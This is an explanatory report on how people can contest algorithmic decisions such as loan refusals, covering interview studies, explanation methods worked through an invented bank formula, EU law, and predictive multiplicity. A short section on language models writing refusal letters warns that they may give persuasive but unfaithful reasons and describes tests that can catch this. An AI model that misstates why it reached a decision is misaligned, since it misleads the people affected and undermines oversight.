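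People who know little about AI may still need information about the model. Many participants said they were unsure how they would use it, which is a reason to give it to someone who can help them. An experienced adviser, for instance, might ask whether a street code is a proxy for the income or ethnicity of the people who live there. Some participants raised concerns about the system only after reading the information sheet, and a few said they wouldn't have read it outside the interview. A deployer that only asks people what they want to know will therefore miss some of their needs. Asking again after they have seen the material, as Yurrita and colleagues did, reduces the problem.

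The interviews also covered the procedure for contesting a decision. Participants generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen to them, and many wanted the reviewer to understand AI. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge who could ask questions on their behalf. Participants preferred to sort out their own cases individually but thought a challenge to the system itself would work better if people brought it as a group. They agreed that correcting the system's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One participant proposed that officials contact a flagged person and talk through the reasons before issuing any warning.

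### People who cannot contest alone

Everyone in the holiday-rental study had at least a bachelor's degree and was used to dealing with digital platforms. People who depend on public services are often in a much weaker position. In *Understanding contestability on the margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied how people in India and the United States follow up and contest decisions about public services. They found significant barriers, which people get past with help from intermediaries such as lawyers and workers at non-governmental organisations. The researchers call this help "accompaniment", a term from global health for open-ended support to people who have to deal with harmful social systems.

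According to Harvard CRCS's project page *Contestability on the Margins*, housing assistance was already hard to navigate before it used algorithms. Explaining the algorithm would not remove those obstacles. For example, a better explanation of her score is little help to someone who can't get to an office before the deadline. Karusala and colleagues conclude that public services should themselves do more to prevent denials and make contesting possible, such as telling people about their legal defences.

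This makes the adviser an important user of explanations in her own right. *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface, designed with users, to help social counsellors understand and contest the output of a system for detecting welfare fraud. A counsellor who handles many such cases has a reason to learn how the system works that a claimant with one letter may never have.

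### What experts add

For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI design and regulation from European universities and public institutions. The experts sorted 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or contest a decision, into groups of their own choosing. They then discussed an algorithm that France's family benefits agency uses to detect fraud, from the viewpoints of the agency and a fictional claimant it had flagged.

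Participants often put the explanation cards in one group but divided the contestation cards among several, with titles such as "rectification", "judicial remedies" and "auditing". Someone promised the chance to contest a decision could therefore expect anything from a corrected record to a court case, so a deployer needs to state clearly what it is offering.

The researchers distinguish descriptive from normative explanations, much as others distinguish explanation from justification. The experts considered descriptive explanations insufficient for contesting a decision. They thought collective challenges were better than individual ones for contesting patterns of decisions, but that the EU had not explored them enough. The researchers also separate legal proceedings from channels outside the courts, such as mediation or an ombudsperson. Most of the experts knew the judicial channels well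 but not the others, so a needs study that consulted only such experts might overlook the cheapest channels.

State and colleagues asked legal experts to assess specific explanations of a loan refusal under the GDPR. They contacted about 30 people, received nine completed questionnaires and held six interviews. The questionnaire asked the experts to answer as the bank's in-house legal adviser. Each expert saw a chart of how much each input mattered to the model overall, and two of three explanations of the individual refusal. The first was a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered this customer's score. The second was a set of counterfactual examples, which show changes that would have led to approval. The third was a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome.

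The experts found the overall chart the least useful because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. A small majority thought the counterfactual examples would help a customer contest the refusal, partly because she could check whether the bank had entered her data correctly. But they didn't think the examples would let her check whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought the examples would please a customer who wanted to improve her finances and reapply, but couldn't see how they would help anyone assess discrimination. The experts were evenly split on whether the feature attribution would help a customer contest the decision. Only four people assessed the rules, and they disagreed about how clear the rules were.

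With so few answers, the ranking of the methods means little. The similarity between the lawyers' and homeowners' complaints matters more, since the two studies used different methods and cases. Neither group thought a list of influential inputs gave enough of a reason for the decision. In the interviews, two legal experts argued strongly for adding a justification, and one observed that people's own arguments mostly don't appear in such explanations.

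### Who needs what, and when

The table lists these needs. The studies were not designed to interview working reviewers or judges, so the entries for them are inferred, as is much of the timing.

| Party | What they need | When | In what form | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | The facts held against her, the rule, how to object and whom to contact | With the decision, or before any penalty | One plain page, then a conversation | Too little detail for her adviser |
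| Adviser | The full file, the policy, the model's treatment of the case, similar cases | Early enough to meet the deadline | A complete copy of the record | Other people's privacy, trade secrets |
| Group of affected people | The system's purpose, data sources, test results and repeated errors | Before launch, and when errors recur | Public documents and anonymised cases | Risk that people game the system |
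| Reviewer | The file, the score, her account, and enough technical knowledge to question the score | Before speaking to her | The full record and access to technical staff | Limited staff time |
| Deployer | Likely mistakes, and why challenges succeed | Before sending the decision, and after each review | Checks on cases and a log of results | Cost, and liability for errors it finds |
| Regulator or court | The legal basis, the system's purpose, and the grounds used at the time | During an inspection or appeal | Dated original records | More detail than most subjects can use |

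### Where the needs conflict

The clearest conflict is over length. Almost all the homeowners wanted short, simple information about their own case, while the legal experts found even technical explanations incomplete. Participants in both studies suggested layers, with a summary first and further detail for anyone who wants it. This is sensible, but the deployer still chooses what goes in the top layer, which may be all that most people read. That layer should start with the facts that only the decision subject can check, such as whether the applicant ever owed money to a particular creditor. The weight of −0.05 can go further down, because the bank can verify its own arithmetic.

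Presenting information in layers won't resolve conflicts over privacy. Some homeowners wanted to compare similar cases and look for repeated errors, but those cases contain other people's records. A homeowner might also want to know who reported her, in case a neighbour bears a grudge, but the city may have let the neighbour report anonymously. Many participants wanted an independent third party, who could help by examining similar cases without passing on the files.

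It is harder to judge how far the bank's interests conflict with the customer's. The experts in State and colleagues' study saw no conflict over the explanations when they answered the questionnaires, but some did in the interviews. One risk raised was that outsiders might use explanations to work out how the model operates. The scenario probably understated the conflict, since it assumed the bank gave truthful explanations voluntarily, and the questionnaire cast the experts as the bank's own advisers.

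Conversations with well-trained reviewers also cost money. One expert interviewed by Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues predicted that institutions doing this properly would be "submerged by requests". In the Australian consultation, the software company Adobe warned that a duty to review decisions could burden small businesses. These were predictions rather than measurements. If many of the challenges turned out to be justified, the fault would lie with the system rather than the appeals process. Yurrita and colleagues suggest using software to support reviewers, and accept that a public body that can't give people a proper hearing may have to stop using an AI system. Checking doubtful cases before the letters go out would reduce the number of challenges and address the homeowners' objection to having to correct the city's errors.

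### Asking the bank's customers

The bank could start by interviewing customers it has recently refused. Yurrita and colleagues cite advice that 10 to 20 participants are enough for interviews of this kind. They recruited through online housing channels, posters at their institution and personal contacts, which may help explain why everyone they interviewed was a graduate. The bank should also recruit through debt advice charities, and interview the charities' advisers separately.

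Studying real refusals would avoid the main weakness of this evidence. The homeowners reacted to an imaginary letter about a system that had never run, and the legal experts were partly guessing what an average customer would understand. People with a real loan at stake may read more carefully, or give up sooner than they expect.

The interviewer could show each customer a draft letter and ask what she would do next, then show her the file and ask again. If she spots a mistake only in the file, the detail that revealed it belongs in the letter. Asking whether she likes the letter isn't enough. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) describes loan experiments in which explanations and appeal mechanisms made people see the process as fairer, but a customer can think a process is fair and still overlook someone else's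 debt listed in her file.

Interviews like these would probably lead the bank to send the invented applicant a letter with the date, amount and creditor for each missed payment, the bank's rule on missed payments, and the telephone number of someone with the power to change the decision. The bank could also ask in the letter whether anything unusual had caused a missed payment, which would prompt her to mention the hospital.

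## Choosing an explanation and knowing what it can prove

Once a deployer has found out what people want to know, it has to produce an explanation for each decision. It can show the arithmetic if it uses a short formula, but for a model with hundreds of inputs it will probably rely on software that feeds altered copies of a person's file into the model and records how the output changes. Developers call this approach model-agnostic because it works on any model without access to its inner workings.

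The methods are easiest to follow when applied to the invented loan refusal. The bank's formula starts at 0.30, adds 0.10 for each thousand euros of monthly income, subtracts 0.05 for each missed payment and adds 0.02 for each year in the job. The applicant scored 0.46 and needed more than 0.50.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning in 2017. To find a change that would have got the applicant her loan, keep two of her inputs fixed and solve for the third. Without the income term, her score is 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.24. Income must therefore add more than 0.26, which takes more than €2,600 a month. Doing the same for each input gives three counterfactuals. The bank would have approved her with:

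- a monthly income above €2,600 instead of €2,200;
- one missed payment instead of two, for a score of 0.51;
- more than four years in her job instead of two.

An income of €2,500 combined with three years in the job would also have given her 0.51. Nobody can solve a complicated model this way, so software searches through altered files for one that is close to the original but gets a different answer.

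Which file counts as closest depends on how the software measures distance. If it counts income in thousands of euros, the applicant needs a change of just over 0.4 in income, 1 in missed payments or just over 2 in years, so changing income gives the closest file. If it counts income in hundreds, the income change becomes just over 4, so changing missed payments gives the closest file. Developers often rescale the inputs to reduce this problem, but they still have to choose a scale. Huang and Grote call the assumption that a sensible measure of similarity exists "contentious".

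### Feature attribution

The numbers in a feature attribution depend on a reference point. Suppose the bank uses its average applicant, who earns €2,800 a month, has 0.5 missed payments and has spent five years in the job. That person would score 0.655.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,200 | €2,800 | 0.10 × (2.2 − 2.8) | −0.06 |
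| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −0.05 × (2 − 0.5) | −0.075 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 5 | 0.02 × (2 − 5) | −0.06 |

The contributions add up to −0.195, which is exactly the difference between 0.655 and her 0.46.

SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, extends this to complicated models. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. In outline, the method starts from the reference point, swaps in the person's values one at a time and measures how much the score changes at each step. It then averages each input's effect over every possible order of swapping. The order makes no difference in the loan formula because each input has a separate term, but it would matter if, for example, a missed payment counted double for people on low incomes.

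The choice of reference point can change which factors seem to matter. Suppose the bank compared the applicant with a typical refused customer who earns €2,000, has two missed payments and has spent three years in the job. That customer also scores 0.46. Income would then contribute +0.02, time in the job −0.02 and missed payments nothing. Both sets of numbers are correct, but an applicant who received the second set would have no reason to look into her missed payments.

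### LIME and anchors

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near one person. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published it in 2016. The software goes through these steps:

1. It invents many applicants whose inputs are close to the person's.
2. It runs the model on each of them and records the score.
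3. It fits a linear formula, with one weight per input, to those scores.
4. It reports the weights as the explanation.

LIME would recover the weights 0.10, −0.05 and 0.02 from the bank's scores because the bank's formula is linear. For a nonlinear model, LIME's weights describe only the slope near the applicant. A LIME weight therefore indicates which way her score would move if an input changed a little, while an attribution measures how far the input has already moved her score from the reference point.

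An anchor is a set of conditions under which applicants similar to the person nearly always get the same decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced anchors in 2018. One anchor for the refusal is "income of €2,200 or less, at least two missed payments and no more than four years in the job". Nobody who meets those conditions can score above 0.30 + 0.22 − 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.50, so the bank refuses them all.

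An anchor's precision is the share of sampled applicants meeting its conditions who get the same decision. The rule above has a precision of 1. A shorter rule, "two missed payments and two years in the job", fails for anyone earning more than €2,600. If 95 of 100 sampled applicants who meet the shorter rule earn no more than that, its precision is 0.95. The bank could raise the precision by sampling incomes closer to the applicant's, without changing the rule or the model.

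### Adding an intuition

All these outputs describe what the model does, but a challenger also needs a reason to think the model should have acted differently. In 2018, Selbst and Barocas argued that people can find that reason by comparing an explanation with their intuitions about how such decisions ought to work. Freiesleben and colleagues call this the most detailed account of how explanations help people contest decisions and illustrate it with a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers.

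In one experiment, researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, with no limit on its depth. It refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight. The applicant could therefore have got a loan by asking for more money, which hardly makes sense if larger debts are harder to repay. The tree was deliberately a poor model. It was right in 68% of cases, while approving everybody would have been right in about 70%.

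This does not prove that the refusal was wrong, although the applicant would understandably think so. The tree might have been right to refuse 1,344 and wrong to approve 1,382. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of error to show how much such a clash proves.

| Level | What it means for a refused applicant | Can an explanation and a sound intuition establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would in fact have repaid | No |
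| Epistemic contestability | Her true characteristics made her a good enough risk by the bank's own threshold | No |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for some set of inputs close to hers | Yes, with a counterfactual or an anchor |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some set of inputs close to hers, perhaps without affecting any decision | Yes, with LIME |

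The higher levels give stronger grounds for overturning a decision. Most models make some errors, so the lower two levels give the bank little reason to change its decision about her.

### An error in somebody else's decision

Theorem 1 of Freiesleben and colleagues concerns counterfactuals and the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. If two such people should get the same decision and the model gives them different ones, it must be wrong about at least one of them, but the theorem doesn't establish which.

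In one of their counterexamples, applicants differ only in one characteristic, x, which runs from 0 to 1, and each person's true chance of repaying equals x. The bank lends if it estimates that chance at more than 0.5. Its model is badly wrong, estimating the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x when x is 0.5 or more. People count as similar if their values of x are less than 0.1 apart.

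An applicant whose true chance of repaying is 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the bank refuses her. Another, whose true chance is 0.26, gets an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. (The original example uses 0.25, where the estimate falls exactly on the threshold of 0.50.) The refused applicant objects that the two of them are nearly identical and deserve the same decision. She is right, but the bank's mistake was lending to the other applicant, since both true chances are below the threshold.

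The intuition is also weakest close to the threshold, which is where people are most likely to rely on it. Even a bank that knew everyone's true chance of repaying would approve someone at 0.501 and refuse someone at 0.499. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two similar applicants aged 17 and 18, of whom only the older can legally borrow. The loan applicant could complain that one missed payment shouldn't separate her from a customer who scored 0.51, but any bank that uses a threshold will treat some similar applicants differently.

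### Wrong directions and overlooked reasons

Theorem 2 starts from the intuition that an input should push the score in a particular direction. If LIME gives that input a weight with the opposite sign, the model's estimate must be wrong for someone nearby, provided that LIME's linear formula fits the model closely enough. The fit is close enough if the formula's average squared error in approximating the model is smaller than the variance that this input alone produces in the formula. With a worse fit, the opposite sign might come from LIME's approximation. The proof also assumes that LIME samples only nearby applicants and varies each input independently.

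Even an explanation that fits the model perfectly may not reveal a wrong decision. In the same invented model, someone with x = 0.60 gets an estimate of 0.80. Near her, the estimates fall as x rises, although the true chance of repaying increases. LIME would fit these estimates exactly, with a slope of −2, and she could correctly say that the model has the relationship backwards. Yet everyone less than 0.1 away from her has a true chance and an estimate above 0.5, so they all rightly get their loans.

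Theorem 3 compares an anchor for refusing a loan with a sound rule for approving one, such as "anyone with this much in savings should get the loan". If the anchor has a precision of 0.95, the model approves 5% of the sampled applicants who meet it. If more than 5% of those applicants also meet the savings rule, the model must be refusing at least one nearby applicant whom it should approve.

As stated, the theorem assumes that the sound rule applies to the person who objects, but in that case the rule alone proves that refusing her was wrong, and she doesn't need the anchor. In the counterexample, the person is at 0.55 and the rule covers only people below 0.5, so the limited conclusion fits rules that cover her neighbours but not her. If a rule does cover her, she still has to get the bank to accept it. A bank will find it hard to deny a rule it has published, so applicants have good reason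 to ask for the lending policy as well as an explanation of the model.

The theorems assume that the intuition of the person objecting is correct, but often it won't be. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a very high income may go with unstable self-employment, so there could be good reason for a model to score it lower.

An explanation can also look sensible when the decision is wrong. Suppose the bank's formula exactly predicts everyone's chance of repaying when their records are accurate. An explanation of the formula could then never conflict with a sound intuition about it. Refusing the applicant would still be a mistake, because the bank used a file containing a namesake's missed payment. A corrected record would give her grounds for reversal that analysing the formula could not.

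### When a counterfactual is enough

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell thought counterfactuals could help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote report that the three argued counterfactuals could protect people more than the GDPR was expected to. Counterfactuals also take little computation and are easy to understand. Freiesleben and colleagues object that Wachter and her co-authors never explained when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed.

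Huang and Grote partly fill that gap with the example of a job applicant who learns, "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." They think this explanation may by itself support a demand that the employer revoke the decision. The applicant's objection is that his race made a difference at all, and the counterfactual is direct evidence that it did in his own case. It doesn't matter to this objection whether the model would have predicted his performance correctly.

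This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern whether a model predicts correctly, not objections to norms. But it means an explanation is much more useful for some complaints than for others. The counterfactual with one fewer missed payment proves that the payment the loan applicant missed while in hospital made a difference, since she would have scored 0.51 without it. She has a strong case if the bank accepts that it shouldn't penalise people for being ill, but the counterfactual won't persuade a bank that doesn't accept this.

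Many cases also need evidence from outside the model. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his condition lowered the result and had little bearing on the work. Reports from his earlier jobs could help him do this, but another applicant given the same counterfactual might have none.

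In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that a non-vegan with an otherwise identical file would not be. That looks reasonable because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that has left him with too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue doesn't apply. The counterfactual gives him something specific to dispute, but only if he knows enough medicine to see the problem.

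Huang and Grote also set a lower bar than the theorems, since they require only enough evidence to trigger a review. A clash as odd as the one over 1,344 and 1,382 surely justifies one. The mere existence of some error nearby is not enough, because nearly every refusal would then need a review.

### Who chooses the counterfactual

The bank could truthfully give the loan applicant any of the counterfactuals above, but only the one about missed payments would help her find the mistake. If she learns that she needed "one missed payment instead of two" and remembers missing only one, she will know something is wrong. Learning that she needed an income above €2,600 would probably lead her to look for a better-paid job instead.

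Software designed for recourse is more likely to give the second answer, because its developers try to suggest changes that people can make. She can earn more, but she can't go back and pay an old bill on time. Huang and Grote find the same conflict in discrimination cases, where people can't readily change the inputs that matter most, such as race and age. They therefore reject the idea that one counterfactual can serve both purposes.

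The closest counterfactual may not help a person contest a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. They argue that he should be free to rely on the counterfactual about race, even if the software counts the extra year as the smaller change.

Checking for every such problem is a lot of work, because each combination of characteristics needs its own check. A model might reject someone who differs from her only in being white, and someone who differs only in being a man, but accept someone who differs in both. Two characteristics that a deployer shouldn't consider require three checks, three require seven, and ten require 1,023. A deployer that wants to hide something can pick a harmless counterfactual from the many available, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

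Huang and Grote would let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. The loan applicant could ask what would have happened with one missed payment, then with none. The number is limited because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. People may also waste their queries if they don't know which facts matter, so Huang and Grote suggest giving them a case worker who knows the field and the system. They concede that this removes much of the cost advantage of counterfactuals.

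For errors in the data, they recommend the much simpler step of showing applicants their records and asking whether the records are correct. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. The right counterfactual would reveal the mistake, but the bank can't know which one that is. Asking the applicant to check the record would also be the quickest way to find the namesake's payment, and the bank could do it before calculating any score.

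### Explanations that change or mislead

A truthful explanation may also be fragile. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), small changes in a person's data can change the explanation, and an adversary can train a model to have unstable counterfactuals. SHAP can also be manipulated, and it can be sensitive to the model's behaviour on unrealistic combinations of inputs, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job.

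Freiesleben and colleagues prove no theorem about attribution, but they doubt a related method, counterfactual Shapley values. The method relies heavily on the model's output for people very unlike the person in question, so they think it can't reliably detect even an inaccuracy in cases similar to hers.

*We Need Explanation Cards* proposes that each explanation come with a plain statement of what the reader can and can't conclude from it, based on technical guarantees about that explanation. A card for the loan applicant's missed-payment counterfactual might state that the bank would have approved the same application with one fewer missed payment. It might also warn that nobody has checked whether the missed payments are hers, and that the bank may use a different model next year. Such a card would probably be more useful to her than a more sophisticated explanation, though that would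 depend on the bank being frank about its own uncertainty.

### What lawyers require of the methods

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares explanation methods with European law on data protection, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability. It concludes that each field requires different properties and that existing methods don't fully satisfy any of them. The methods fall short mainly in correctness (whether an explanation matches what the model does) and in estimating how much confidence an explanation deserves.

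*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explainable AI (XAI) methods by their potential to comply with the AI Act. A legal expert on the team grouped the Act's demands for explanation by criteria including who receives the explanation and what it has to explain. For each demand, the team then decided whether three properties (faithfulness to the model, robustness and complexity) are mandatory or merely desirable.

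A ranking like this could help a bank choose between SHAP and anchors. But faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model, so a top-ranked method could still give a perfect account of a refusal based on the wrong person's debts. The legal experts whom State and colleagues consulted tended to judge whether an explanation complied with the GDPR by how far it would let the customer exercise her rights, and no method clearly passed.

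*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) uses credit scoring to argue that technical explanations aren't enough, and that the EU's right to explanation must also include a legal justification for the decision. This goes further than the EU's top court did in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case.

Older guidance gives Górski some support. State and colleagues quote the Article 29 Working Party, a former advisory body of European data protection authorities. It advised that a lender relying on a credit score must be able to explain "it and the rationale" to the customer, and recommended telling people why the lender considers each category of data. A lender can't get those reasons from a counterfactual, an attribution, a LIME weight or an anchor. Someone there has to write down why it counts missed payments, for example, and be ready to defend the answer.

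### Reasons written by a language model

A bank could ask a large language model to write the refusal letter, and the result would probably read much better than a table of contributions. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* warns that such explanations may be persuasive but unfaithful, giving reasons that differ from what produced the decision. The paper predicts this risk rather than demonstrating it in a test, but deployers can check for it.

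How the bank checks the letter depends on what the language model does. If the model only puts the formula's result into words, the bank can compare the letter with the calculation. A letter that cited the applicant's short time in her job but left out her missed payments would be misleading, because the missed payments lowered her score more, relative to the average applicant, than her time in the job did.

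If the language model makes the decision itself, there is no separate calculation to compare with the letter, so the bank would have to rerun the case with altered inputs, much as it would for a counterfactual. Suppose the model's only stated reason is the two missed payments. If it still refuses the applicant after the bank removes both, they can't be the only reason. If it approves her when the bank changes only her surname, the letter has left out the surname's effect on the decision. The bank should repeat each test several times, since a language model may give different answers to the same question.

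For important decisions based on structured data, *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* recommends that deployers use models simple enough to read directly, though it acknowledges that this isn't enough.

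## Gathering evidence that the decision is wrong

An explanation of the model rarely proves that the refusal was a mistake, so the applicant needs evidence about her own case. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think should lead a deployer, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The bank's standard is to lend to anyone whose true chance of repaying exceeds 0.50, so she doesn't have to argue that the threshold is unjust. But she needs the bank's cooperation to use each kind of evidence.

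| Evidence | What it is meant to show | What she needs from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs | The bank relied on false information about her | Her record, and the result for corrected values |
| Overruling evidence | A fact outside the model would change the decision | A way to submit the fact, and someone who will weigh it |
| Predictive multiplicity | Equally good models disagree about her | The number of models on each side |

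### A wrong entry in the file

Removing the namesake's missed payment raises the applicant's score from 0.46 to 0.51. To show this, she must be able to see the record, where she may notice the unfamiliar debt, and then find out what score the formula gives without it. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access for testing such changes. Like the queries that Huang and Grote suggest, it lets the person choose a limited number of inputs and see the model's estimate for each.

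Their Theorem 5 sets out when a wrong input makes a decision wrong. As before, x̃ is the file the bank holds and x her true record. Let d̂ be the decision the bank's model makes, and d the decision that the bank's threshold requires given a person's true chance of repaying. The theorem assumes that the model decides correctly when its inputs are correct, so d̂(x) = d(x). If she proves that her true record is x, and the model decides differently on the two files, then

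d̂(x̃) ≠ d̂(x) = d(x)

and the refusal was wrong. In her case, d̂(x̃) is the refusal at 0.46 and d̂(x) is the loan at 0.51.

The bank can hardly reject the assumption, because it would have to distrust its formula's score of 0.51 after relying on its score of 0.46. The assumption can also be weaker in this proof than in the theorem, since the model only has to be right about her corrected file. But a correction that leaves the result unchanged proves nothing about the decision. If she earned €2,300 a month and the bank had recorded €2,200, correcting her income alone would raise her score to 0.47, and the bank would still refuse her.

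In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) says that people who receive an explanation but can't check it have "explanation without evidence". Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the disputes that had ended, claimants with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

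Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases people bring and doesn't prove that access causes success. The coding adds to the problem because borderline cases counted as partial access if the claimant could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that probably have better cases anyway. Even with full access, six claimants lost because American law shields online platforms from liability.

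### A fact the model never considers

The applicant did miss that payment, so the hospital letter can't correct the file, and the formula has no input for illness. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact like the illness overruling evidence if taking it into account would move the person's chance of repaying across the threshold. They compare it to the drafts, handwritten notes and version history that a student accused of cheating on an essay shows her professor.

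Suppose the namesake's payment stayed on file and the applicant relied on the letter alone. She would need to gain more than 0.04, and the penalty for the payment she missed in hospital is 0.05, so the bank would have to accept that such a payment deserves less than a fifth of the usual penalty. The letter proves that she was in hospital, but not that the penalty should be so much smaller. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that deployers usually have no estimate that includes the new fact, so the person has to explain why it matters, and the two sides often end up negotiating.

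Their argument for considering such facts rests on the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947 and which holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available. Theorem 6 applies this principle to a bank that knows each person's true chance of repaying given its files, and can also learn that chance given an extra fact. According to the theorem, using the fact never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, meaning loans to people who default and refusals of people who would have repaid.

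This is true for a threshold of 0.50 but not for every threshold, a restriction the theorem omits. A cautious bank might lend only to applicants whose chance of repaying is above 0.90. If every applicant in a group has a 0.91 chance, the bank lends to all of them and is wrong about 9%. A new fact then splits the group into equal halves, with chances of 1.00 and 0.82. The bank refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is now wrong about 41% of the whole group. The fact still serves the bank's aims despite the additional mistakes, because a bank with a threshold of 0.90 considers one default nine times as bad as one mistaken refusal.

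The theorem also assumes that the bank learns the fact whether or not it helps the applicant. In practice, she will send the documents that support her case and may leave out the rest. A bank that accepts the hospital letter could reasonably ask whether the illness still affects her income.

### Equally good models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement about one person among models that perform equally well overall. It arises because developers choose the type of model, its settings and its training data, and the software often adds randomness, so other reasonable choices would have produced a different model. Even the bank's short formula could change if the bank refitted it to another sample of past borrowers. If the weight on income came out at 0.12 instead of 0.10 and the other weights stayed the same, the applicant would score 0.504 and get the loan.

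Researchers call a group of comparably good models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, define the set by accuracy. If the best model is g₀, the set contains every model g for which

acc(g) ≥ acc(g₀) − ε

where acc is the share of cases a model gets right and ε is the loss of accuracy that the developer tolerates. Freiesleben and colleagues instead include the models that the same selection process could have produced, so that each also reflects the developers' knowledge of the field.

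Suppose that both missed payments really were the applicant's, and that 38 of 100 such models would approve her while 62 would refuse. Theorem 4 uses this split to calculate a minimum probability of error. Given her true chance of repaying, only one decision can be correct:

- If the bank should approve her, the 62 models that refuse are wrong, so a model drawn at random errs with probability 0.62.
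- If the bank should refuse her, the 38 models that approve are wrong, so a model drawn at random errs with probability 0.38.

Nobody knows which of these is true, but the probability of error is at least 0.38 either way. In general, if a share *a* of the models approves,

P(error) ≥ min(*a*, 1 − *a*).

The theorem requires accurate inputs, so the example has to treat both payments as hers. If the bank fed the namesake's debt to all 100 models, they might all refuse her, and the bound would be zero even though the refusal was a mistake.

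Frohnapfel and colleagues call the smaller share the conflict ratio. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses another measure, self-consistency, which is the probability that two randomly drawn models agree about a person. For the applicant, it is 0.38² + 0.62², or about 0.53, barely more than the 0.50 probability that two coin tosses match.

### What the disagreement proves

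The bound applies to a model drawn at random, whereas the applicant wants to know about the model that refused her. If the refusal is correct, only the 38 models that approved her are wrong, and the bank's model isn't one of them. The bound would also be 0.38 if 62 models approved her and 38 refused, although that split would favor her much more. And because the smaller share can't exceed half, the bound alone can't show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. It also doesn't mean that this refusal has a 38% chance of being wrong, which would follow only if the share of models giving each answer matched the probability that the answer is correct.

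Freiesleben and colleagues nevertheless treat multiplicity as grounds for reversing a decision unless the deployer has good reason to think its own model is better. That seems too strong. The disagreement between the models shows that the refusal depended on which one the bank chose, and the bank can't defend that choice by pointing to accuracy. This is a good reason to review the case, but not enough to decide it in her favour.

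Philosophers also disagree about whether such arbitrariness wrongs anyone. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites Creel and Hellman's view that isolated arbitrary decisions are not a moral problem in themselves, unless some other right makes them one. This view is plausible if the applicant can try another bank, but less so if every bank uses the same model. The burden may also be unequal. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research showing that predictions vary most near the decision threshold and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

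The size of the split depends on how the bank builds the set of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which half the cases were undecidable by design. When they trained 10,000 models on one fixed sample, the models disagreed much less than they should have. Training only 200 models, each on its own random resample of the data, gave a good approximation of the expected disagreement.

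They also set ε at 0.1. The best model in their test on American survey data was right in about 78% of cases, so a model that was right in 68% could have joined the set. A bank could fairly deny that two such models are equally good. But a bank could also hide disagreement between models by setting ε close to zero, so it should choose ε before anyone knows which applicants the choice will affect. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly recommend building the set without regard to the individual's data.

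### What the deployer should do about a split

The sensible response depends on why the models' results differ. If their scores for the applicant all lie between 0.46 and 0.53, she is a borderline risk under every model, and new facts such as the hospital letter could settle the matter. If the scores run from 0.20 to 0.80, they give the bank little information about her, and it should gather more or decide without the models.

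*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, which deals with medicine, recommends leaving unstable cases to human review and finds that this eliminates measurable multiplicity. But reviewers may also disagree with one another, or simply follow the score they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers have generally not tested whether differences between models affect people's decisions. It describes a field experiment in college admissions that randomizes which of two equally accurate models supplies the score a reviewer sees. A bank that refers the applicant's case to a reviewer should show the reviewer both the score of 0.46 and the 38–62 split.

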